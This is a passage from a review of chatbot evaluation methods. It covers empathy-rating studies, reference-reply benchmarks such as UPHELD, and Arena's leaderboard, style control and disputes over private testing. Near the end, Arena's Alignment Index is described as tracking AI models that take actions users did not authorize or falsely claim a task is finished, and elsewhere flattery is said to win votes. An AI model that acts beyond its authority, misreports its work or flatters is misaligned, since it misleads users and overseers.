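Finch and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicted the students' judgments of quality. Behavior labels generally did best and comparisons worst. Conversations in which the chatbot lacked empathy, went off topic or contradicted itself tended to get lower marks, and mistakes about common knowledge were among the strongest predictors. Displays of expert or encyclopedic knowledge mattered little.

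The four chatbots made six pairs, and the researchers counted how many each measure could distinguish at the 5% significance level. Comparisons separated at most two pairs on any dimension, ratings of whole conversations at most three, and ratings of single replies at most five. Individual behavior labels separated between none and all six. The label that separated all six marked factual errors, which predicted quality poorly, so a measure can distinguish chatbots well by something their users hardly notice.

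This result conflicts with the earlier ACUTE-Eval study, which found that comparisons usually revealed more differences than ratings did. One exception in that study was engagingness in conversations with people, where ratings showed significant differences for five of nine pairs and comparisons for only three. The designs also differed, since Finch and colleagues had only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots and allowed raters to choose neither. It is hard to conclude from these two studies whether comparisons are generally better or worse than ratings.

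Labeling a conversation took a median of 15 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for rating it as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommended whole-conversation ratings for measuring overall quality and behavior labels for identifying faults. The researchers judged each label's importance by how well it predicted the students' verdicts, so preference remained the answer key. The labels' importance may have changed since 2022. The chatbots in the study violated common sense in about 15–20% of replies, and if newer chatbots rarely do so, that fault would explain little of the difference between good and bad conversations.

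### A return to the reference reply

UPHELD, a more recent benchmark, again compares replies with a reference. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters through Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the three researchers work. The scriptwriters wrote both sides of conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone, planning a trip or following a recipe. Language models then read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next turn. The abstract gives a total of more than 36,000 per-turn human annotations, but the data section gives 30,715 sets of labels from five raters each.

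Raters saw the scriptwriter's turn and the model's turn without being told which was which. They judged whether the two had the same content, whether they sounded like the same person, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable way to continue. Only the last question measures the quality of the model's reply. The other two measure how closely it resembles the script. The instructions allowed a content score of at most 3 out of 5 for a reply that contained everything in the script and added relevant detail.

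Subasic and colleagues checked 12 automatic scores against what they call expert human judgment, then trained models to combine them. The table shows correlations for some of these. The types of coefficient differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Automatic score | Same content | Same style |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Matching words by meaning (BERTScore) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
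| Similarity of whole messages | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Model judges, four prompts | 0.23–0.40 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Best combination of the scores | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The model judges did no better than much older methods. Their prompts were part of the reason, as none of the four asked about style and one asked whether the reply seemed natural and human, which is a different question. But when the researchers gave a judge the raters' own instructions, its correlations were still only 0.36 for content and 0.21 for style. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, the best combination's correlation fell to 0.23 for content and 0.04 for style, though a different combination still reached about 0.5.

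The raters often disagreed with one another too (average kappa 0.33). When all five gave the same answer, a yes/no model judge matched them 93% of the time, compared with about 76% when only two of the five gave the most common answer. The unanimous cases were probably easier, since raters agreed most about the random replies and rephrasings of the script that the researchers had added as tests.

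Subasic and colleagues argue that the one-to-many problem is small here because the conversations have a goal. People may like many kinds of salad, but there are fewer ways to explain how to make a Caesar salad. To test this, they had GPT-4o continue 100 of the scripted conversations twice and then judge whether the two versions had similar content. It judged 93% of the pairs similar, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that GPT-4o tends to repeat itself on such tasks, but a person could still have many good replies to choose from. In one of the paper's own examples, a scriptwriter answers an undecided car buyer by bringing up the Ford F-150 and asking about a test drive, but plenty of other replies would have been fine.

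Every model scored above 80% when raters judged whether its replies were reasonable, and the scores differed little between models. Subasic and colleagues take this as a reason to use reference replies. But the raters may have found the models about equally reasonable. If so, the larger gaps in content and style mainly show which models write like the scriptwriters. A Llama model that the researchers had trained on other UPHELD scripts scored about 40% higher than the base models on both content and style. This is to be expected of a model trained to imitate the scripts, and the study did not test whether users would rather talk to it.

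### Human-like or preferred

Several of these tests assume that a chatbot is better if it sounds more like a person. This was a reasonable approximation in 2019, because a chatbot that kept repeating itself seemed neither human nor pleasant to talk to. But Adiwardana and colleagues cite research from that year in which chatbots came close to people in how engaging they were, but not in how human they seemed.

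*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) found a much larger gap. The researchers compared AI answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They showed 100 university students pairs of answers to the same question, without saying which was AI-generated. The students chose the answer that looked more like a real user's, and the one they would rather like or endorse.

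The study included 134 pairs in which a model had written its answer without an example to imitate. By majority vote, the students judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of these pairs but preferred it in 60.4%. The preference for AI answers was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 68%. The published percentages imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs, the majority preferred the AI answer but thought the other one looked more human.

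Looking human did not necessarily count against an answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested AI answers that they had revised to include less explanation. These looked more human than the real answer in 31% of pairs and won 67% of preference votes. Both figures are higher than for the direct answers, but the confidence intervals for preference overlap.

The students judged single written answers, so the result may not carry over to conversation, where a stiff or long-winded style could become tiring after several turns. Zhang and colleagues also warn that both questions appeared on the same page, so answering one may have influenced the other. After picking the more human answer, a student might have assumed the second question called for a different choice, which would exaggerate the gap, or might have stuck with the same answer, which would hide part of it. Giving each question to a separate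 group would remove this problem.

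## Ratings of empathy in written replies

The students who compared forum answers had not asked the questions. That matters more when someone needs comfort, because the best reply depends on who receives it. Researchers who test emotional fit have used four kinds of judge: the person in distress, an onlooker who reads the exchange, a trained expert and an AI model. These judges often disagree, so whether an AI's reply is rated better than a person's can depend on who judges it.

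### Onlookers

Third parties are the easiest judges to recruit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by ChatGPT. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply reflected the account writer's emotions, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged the three into a compassion score. Participants also chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

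In the third experiment, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline. ChatGPT's replies scored 4.08 for compassion and the volunteers' scored 3.47. Participants who didn't know who had written the replies chose ChatGPT's 74% of the time, and those who did know chose them 62% of the time. ChatGPT's lead in compassion was 0.83 points in the first group and 0.38 in the second.

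This is weaker evidence about crisis work than it sounds. The volunteers had trained to talk to callers by phone, but here they wrote single messages about experiences the researchers composed. Their replies scored no better than those of ordinary people the researchers picked for their empathetic writing. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also warn that recipients might judge the replies differently.

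Still, many studies have found that people rate AI's replies as more empathetic than human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 effect sizes in which AI scored an average of 0.54 standard deviations higher. The paper also reports that AI replies tended to follow a template. A reader can't notice this from a single reply, but someone who uses the same chatbot every week might.

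### The same words with a different label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to emotional situations of their own. The researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written the reply. People who believed that it came from a person rated it as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Participants also gave supposedly human replies lower ratings when they suspected that AI had helped. This result is harder to interpret, because people who disliked a reply may have been quicker to suspect AI.

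An earlier experiment varied the writer and the label separately. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that recipients rated AI-written replies higher but rated replies labelled as AI lower. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people felt equally heard by AI and human writers when the labels were accurate.

If the same words score differently once readers have a belief about their source, the rating depends on the reader and what the reader thinks of the writer, as well as on the text. Hiding the source lets an evaluator learn which message people prefer as a piece of writing. But chatbot users usually know what they are talking to, so labeled ratings may predict their reactions better. The 74% and 62% in the helpline experiment are both correct, but they measure different things.

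Knowing the source of a reply may be a legitimate part of feeling understood. If so, the effect of the label is not simply prejudice against machines, and the source should not always be hidden. An apology, for example, means less if someone else wrote it, even if the wording is perfect. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that a person's empathy shows that the recipient matters to them because it takes effort, while an AI's reply takes none. Rubin and colleagues' results partly support this view. The label mattered most for replies that emphasized shared emotion and care, which readers have most reason to doubt from an AI, whereas a general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings of all replies about equally.

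*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a published response to Perry, argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude to its source. A parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. This is a good reason not to equate feeling supported with being helped. It is a weaker reason to ignore the source label when an evaluator wants to know whether people feel understood, because that feeling depends partly on what they believe about the source.

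Wenger and colleagues tested the argument about effort directly. Recipients felt more heard when they thought the writer had made more effort, but on average they thought the AI had made more effort than the people. They may have been answering as if the AI were human, but even so, knowing that a reply came from a machine did not make it seem effortless.

### Recipients rate their own conversations

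The people who need support can also choose and rate it themselves. In Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a person or an AI. They chose a person 58% of the time. Each participant then received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. Participants rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

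An answer key based on choices would therefore favor people, while one based on ratings would favor AI. The two measures don't necessarily conflict. Each AI reply addressed a situation for which the participant had wanted an AI, and the human replies came from strangers online. Someone might want a person's sympathy and still rate a particular stranger's message poorly.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice, told them which it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6.

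Among the people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a person. Among those who had chosen a person, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy, though it scored higher for satisfaction. That group was smaller (328 people, compared with 616), so a modest difference could have failed to reach significance. But a model judge rated the AI's side of the conversations as equally empathetic whether participants had chosen AI or a person. An evaluator who used only the model judge would have missed the difference between the two groups' experiences.

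Recipients' preferences can also change during a test. After five minutes with an AI, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences toward AI when the topics were personal. An answer key based on first-time users' preferences may therefore be a poor match for regular users.

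### What experts agree on

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, crowd workers and three language models assess conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. They used 21 questions, such as whether the reply asked about the person's feelings. The questions came from four sets of criteria, and the researchers applied each set to 50 conversations.

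The table shows agreement on six of the questions, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes a three-point disagreement much more than a one-point disagreement. The first column gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median answer with the crowd's and with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| What the question asks about | Two experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and model judge |
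|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as advice or a question. They agreed less about whether a reply showed understanding, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy.

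The level of agreement among experts on each question gives a standard for judging the model on that question. If an evaluator instead required a kappa of 0.6 on every question, the model judge would narrowly fail on communicating an understanding of feelings, and the evaluator might blame the model for a question that experts also interpret differently. The judge's failure to recognize dismissive replies is more serious, because its kappa was 0.17 while experts reached 0.49 with each other. An overall figure would hide this failure, since the judge's median kappa across all 21 questions was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for pairs of experts.

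Ordinary accuracy scores would also be misleading. On F1, which credits only exact matches, the experts averaged 64 out of 100 for questions with three possible answers and 32 for questions with seven, even though their agreement, as measured by kappa, was higher on the seven-point questions.

Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the experts' median but compared each expert with only one other expert, so the judge's higher figures in the table do not show that it outperformed the experts. The scores for commit messages have the same mismatch.

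Crowd workers matched the experts much less closely and gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others saw it as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding.

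Expert ratings are a weaker measure of how supported the recipient felt. For nine questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had sought support. On six of them, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness. Weighted kappa also falls when one rater scores everything lower, so the experts could have ranked the replies much as the recipients did and still had a low kappa.

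### What readers and model judges miss

Some features of a reply may matter to the recipient's life without affecting how much anyone likes it. Suppose someone writes that a friend ignored them at a party because she no longer cares. A reply can say that this must have hurt, or it can agree that the friend doesn't care. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) use "endorse" for the second kind of reply, which accepts the user's account of why something happened or who was at fault. They distinguish endorsing from soothing and from reframing, which offers another way to see the situation.

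Researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend version endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist version did the opposite. When 94 laypeople rated a sample of the replies, the three versions scored almost equally for helpfulness, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The laypeople also looked for endorsement directly, and by majority vote they found 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

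The trained raters are not a very reliable reference here, because their kappa on endorsement was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Endorsement can also be appropriate, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether it harmed anyone. But the equal helpfulness ratings show that a preference score can miss a difference in what people are told about their lives.

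Model judges can also make the opposite error and exaggerate differences between replies. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies to people facing verbal harassment, written by language models, laypeople and mental health professionals. A GPT-4o judge rated the models' replies 4.7 standard deviations above the professionals' on emotional validation. When 431 people imagined being the target of the harassment and rated a sample of the replies, the lead was 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings from many readers vary more than ratings from a single judge, which shrinks the second figure. GPT-4o was also judging some replies it had written itself.

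In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some users of an exercise-coaching chatbot rated a deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathetic. The researchers thought the difference was obvious, and a model judge's ratings supported this. They concluded that users may struggle to distinguish levels of empathy but still benefit from it. If so, users' ratings of empathy are a poor guide to which version helps them.

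### Writing emotional fit into a rubric

Some researchers write rubrics that describe a fitting reply. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can adapt their support to a user's personality, using 3,504 invented people and their chat histories. Its rubric scores replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, psychological appropriateness, conversational naturalness, use of the details of the event, and how clearly the reply applies one coping strategy. Under naturalness, the judge must penalize replies that are "overly list-like, encyclopedic, mechanically structured" or that offer many loosely connected options.

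This rule reflects the taste of someone who thinks support should read like a conversation. Many people would agree, but someone deciding what to do after a threat might prefer numbered steps. In Bergner and colleagues' study, AI replies offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies and human replies 1.3, yet the AI replies made readers feel more heard. The study did not vary the number of strategies separately, so readers might have liked the AI replies even more with fewer. The VIBE-Bench rubric scores helpfulness separately from naturalness, so a useful list that loses marks for naturalness could still score well for helpfulness.

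The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the benchmark's reference replies against this rubric, but they did not use the rubric to rank the models. GPT-5-mini wrote the references from an expert-designed template, which raised their naturalness scores. The models earned marks partly for wording that resembled the references, so the experts' taste could still affect the models' scores.

The models also had to choose the right coping strategy for each personality. For highly neurotic users, the reference replies always recommend either avoiding the source of distress or suppressing unwanted thoughts. A reply that helped such a user solve the problem would count as using the wrong strategy. Jiang, Deng and colleagues based the mapping on research that links personality traits to ways of handling emotion, but people may not want a chatbot to recommend the strategies they already tend to use.

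*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each simulated user a life history and a stated set of emotional needs, then judges whether the whole conversation moves toward meeting those needs. This gives the judge a particular person to consider, but the developers still decide what that person needs. A real user can correct such assumptions. Jiang, Deng and colleagues describe their mappings as weak priors, which should not override what users say they prefer.

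## Arena's ranking of models by public vote

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models by judging responses to their own prompts, so no developer has to decide in advance what a user needs. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became the company LMArena before taking its present name. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

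### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before then count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names matters because people may judge a reply differently when they know its source, as they did in the experiment with crisis helpline volunteers.

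Arena discards some votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one filter limits the number of votes counted on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. Another removes conversations in which the user tried to find out a model's name. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose votes look arbitrary. Like the screening of listeners in speech tests, this may exclude some people who paid attention but had unusual tastes.

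Visitors bring their own prompts, so the test changes as people find new uses for AI. But the ranking also depends on who visits and what they ask. Arena (2026) classes about a third of the votes (3,086,586) as concerning software and IT, although Arena presents the text leaderboard as a guide to "everyday chat". Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-placed model by 7 points overall but by 1 point on software and IT prompts. Anyone can vote, whereas HUMAINE, an evaluation that compares rankings across age and background, uses representative samples of raters.

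### The Bradley-Terry model

A model's raw share of wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strength scores. Arena reports the scores on a scale like that of Elo ratings:

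P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead gives model A an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A 200-point lead raises it to 76%. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a 64% win rate could come from 50% wins, 28% ties and 22% losses.

A program finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If model A won 64 of 100 comparisons with model B, and B won 64 of 100 with model C, the program would place A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It would predict that A beats C 76% of the time, even if voters had never compared the two. Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so Arena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

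On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1,501. That 26-point difference gives Gemini an expected win rate of 54% against Claude. Its expected win rate against the second-placed model is only 51%.

A win rate does not show how strongly voters prefer a model. A 54% win rate might mean that most voters see little difference, or that 54% strongly prefer one model and 46% strongly prefer the other. Bradley-Terry gives the same scores in both cases. A single score per model also cannot show that some groups of voters would rank the models differently, which is one reason to consider alternatives such as robust lotteries.

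Arena uses the confidence intervals around models' scores to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst possible rank is calculated the opposite way. These ranges can be very wide when there are few votes. In a French-language ranking from December 2025 on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-placed model had only 179 votes and a score of 1,503 ± 47, so its possible ranks ran from 1 to 38.

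### Style control

A long reply with headings and bullet points may win votes for its appearance. Arena's response to this is style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

Predicted lead of A = (A's score − B's score) + a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in formatting)

The program estimates a, b and the models' scores together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from the models' strength because the same two models meet many times with replies of varying length. If A beats B more often than usual when A's reply is unusually long, the program attributes the extra wins to length. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces a public version of the ranking code, describes this method as an extension of Bradley-Terry for features of the context.

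Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer replies with more formatting and wins 55% of their comparisons. The ordinary calculation would put it 35 points ahead. If length and formatting fully explained its wins, style control would give the two models equal scores.

A longer reply may also contain more useful information, which complicates style control. A model might write long replies when it has a lot of relevant information and short ones when it has little. Longer replies would then win more often, but the calculation could not separate the effect of length from the effect of information, so style control would remove some of the credit for both.

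Formatting can also be part of a good answer. Someone comparing three phones may find a table easier to use than four paragraphs, and preferring it for that reason is not really a bias. The same table would be useless in a spoken reply and odd in a message to a grieving friend. Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, and in August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there while it studied the difference.

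Arena uses similar terms to correct for effects that clearly have nothing to do with quality. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these chats favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Correcting for position is easy to justify, but correcting for length requires a decision about what the ranking should measure.

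The ordinary score is a better guide for someone who will use a chatbot without customizing it, while the style-controlled score is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length and formatting. Style control also reduces the benefit of padding replies. It corrects only for the features Arena measures, though, so a model could still win votes through flattery or a confident tone.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

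Developers can test models on Arena under codenames before releasing them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this gives large companies an unfair advantage. They examined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

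Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic labs. Arena did not require developers to publish every score, so a company could test many versions and release only the one that did best.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Each score reflects the model's strength and some luck in the prompts and voters it got, and the highest score usually belongs to a lucky version. The table shows the average inflation if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, which corresponds to a confidence interval of about ±20.

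| Identical versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Twenty extra points would have moved the fifteenth-placed model on the November 2026 leaderboard up to third.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

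LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. This is true, and two scores with intervals of that size would typically differ by about 15 points. But the objection does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this random variation.

LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulation in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. A 100-point gain from 10 versions requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the random error in the Aya-Vision test.

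LMArena estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if each version received 3,000 votes. Without ties, the random error would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high. Ties reduce the error, which would bring the inflation closer to 11 points.

The company also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. Some of the winning version's lead may be real. For example, if true strength and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will appear about 28 points better than the average, and about half of that lead will be real.

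New votes gradually remove the part of the lead that is due to luck. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, that part halves each time the total number of votes doubles. The real part of the lead remains, but it shows only that the version pleases Arena's voters, whose tastes may differ from those of the developer's other users.

In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until the models had received enough votes after release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Arena still publishes scores only for models that developers choose to release.

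When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. In a ranking based on votes that LMArena published in July 2025, the experimental version came ninth, between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By November 2026, newer models had pushed those two models down to 158th and 161st, while the released Maverick was 260th. The rankings may not be fully comparable, since the July one did not use style control, but a difference of about 100 places suggests that the experimental version's rank was a poor guide to the model people could download.

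### The other disputes

Singh and colleagues also criticized how Arena treated different developers and handled older models. The table compares these criticisms with LMArena's replies. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the study puts fully open-source models in a separate category.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
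| An unstated policy let selected companies test many versions. | Its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many models as capacity allowed. | There was a public policy, but LMArena promised to state "explicitly" that developers could test multiple versions. |
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data. | Open models made up 40.9%. | The figures mostly agree. Adding the study's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%. |
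| Some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's peaked at 3.3%. | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the user experience. | Both sides accept that the rates were unequal. They disagree about whether this was fair. |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate. | The test used 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, with no human votes. | The data helped on similar prompts, but the gain on Arena itself is unknown. |
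| Arena had effectively retired 205 models but officially listed only 47. | It would mark retired models clearly. | LMArena accepted the need for clearer records. |

It is unclear whether all developers had an equal chance to test privately. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI had tested. This is evidence that no rule excluded smaller companies. But Cohere's researchers had learned about the practice by contacting Arena in November 2024, and they submitted some of those models for the study. A developer that never asked might not have known how much testing Arena allowed.

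The researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on data mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the version with the most Arena data scored 65.9%, compared with 66.5% for the version with none. The improvement therefore seems specific to the kinds of prompts Arena receives. Of the prompts Arena received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month.

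Retiring models can distort a ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model retired early would have a score based mostly on English prompts, even if it was best at Russian, and this would also affect the scores of the models it had been compared with. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers chose the win rates for that simulation, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how much it has affected Arena.

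### How two votes changed first place

Huang and colleagues, from MIT and IBM, tested whether a few votes could decide which model ranked first. They used 57,477 votes from an older Arena dataset, in which two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Removing two votes, about 0.003% of the total, swapped first and second place.

The method for choosing the two votes estimates how much each vote affects the difference between two models' scores, removes the votes with the largest effect, and recalculates the ranking to check that the order has changed. In both votes, one GPT-4 version lost to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

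Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote has more influence the further its result is from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and loses, the result differs from the prediction by 0.95. A loss to an equally strong opponent differs by only 0.5, so it lowers the model's score less.

A single upset has little effect on a score based on thousands of votes. For a model with 5,000 votes against a typical range of opponents, removing one loss that had only a 5% chance of happening would raise its score by about 0.17 points, and removing two would raise it by about a third of a point. Two votes can therefore change the order only if the models are almost exactly tied. A model that leads by a third of a point is expected to win about 50.05% of the time, an advantage no user would notice. By the same calculation, closing the 7-point gap between first and second place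 in November 2026 would take about 40 such upsets.

The ranking was much more stable when Huang and colleagues removed votes at random. The same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the votes (about 575), and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%.

Confidence intervals did not entirely solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the ranking in which models with overlapping intervals could share first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared it. Any rule for declaring a tie has a cutoff, and a few votes can move a model across it.

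Rankings that don't use human preferences can also be this sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley-Terry ranking of the NBA, even though the results of the games are undisputed. Removing 9 of 49,938 comparisons changed a ranking based on a model judge's verdicts on Arena prompts.

MT-Bench was much more robust. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters helped. But the dataset contained only six models, and a ranking is more stable when the leader is further ahead.

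The study shows why a company's claim to be "number one" may mean very little. It does not show that Arena's scores are useless, since two nearly equal models should have nearly equal scores. Manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred dishonest votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### A business with measures beyond votes

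Arena now earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed reports on how models perform, based on feedback from Arena's visitors. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, Constantin (2026) reported that its annualized revenue, which is recent income projected over a full year, had reached $100 million by June 2026. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million evaluations by then.

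Reuters reported in January 2026 that investors had valued Arena at $1.7 billion. By October, a $200 million funding round had valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena has a conflict of interest because it sells services to the developers it ranks, although that is not evidence that payment affects anyone's rank. Outsiders can inspect its ranking code and some of its votes, but not the scores that developers choose to keep private.

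Arena has also added measures that do not depend on a vote. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, such as building a website. Arena records, among other things, whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. Some of this is still evidence of preference. A user who downloads a file probably thinks it is worth having, but the file may still be wrong.

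These measures also require decisions about what counts as good performance. Agent Arena's original score for steerability, or how well a model responds to correction, counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. This gave models more chances to earn credit when they made more mistakes, and no credit when they got everything right. Arena changed the score in September 2026 so that it also rewards models for needing fewer corrections. In October, Arena changed a measure of how reliably models run computer commands, and it now uses another model to judge which failures were the tested model's fault.

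Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, tracks problems that a voter might not notice. It covers actions the user did not authorize, claims attributed to the wrong source, and false statements that a task is finished. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version and that Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. On the text leaderboard the following month, Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. The two rankings cover different tasks, so a company can do well on one and less well on the other. Arena still relies on votes to judge whether a reply sounds natural or comforts the reader, which the index does not measure.

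## Why raters disagree in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref

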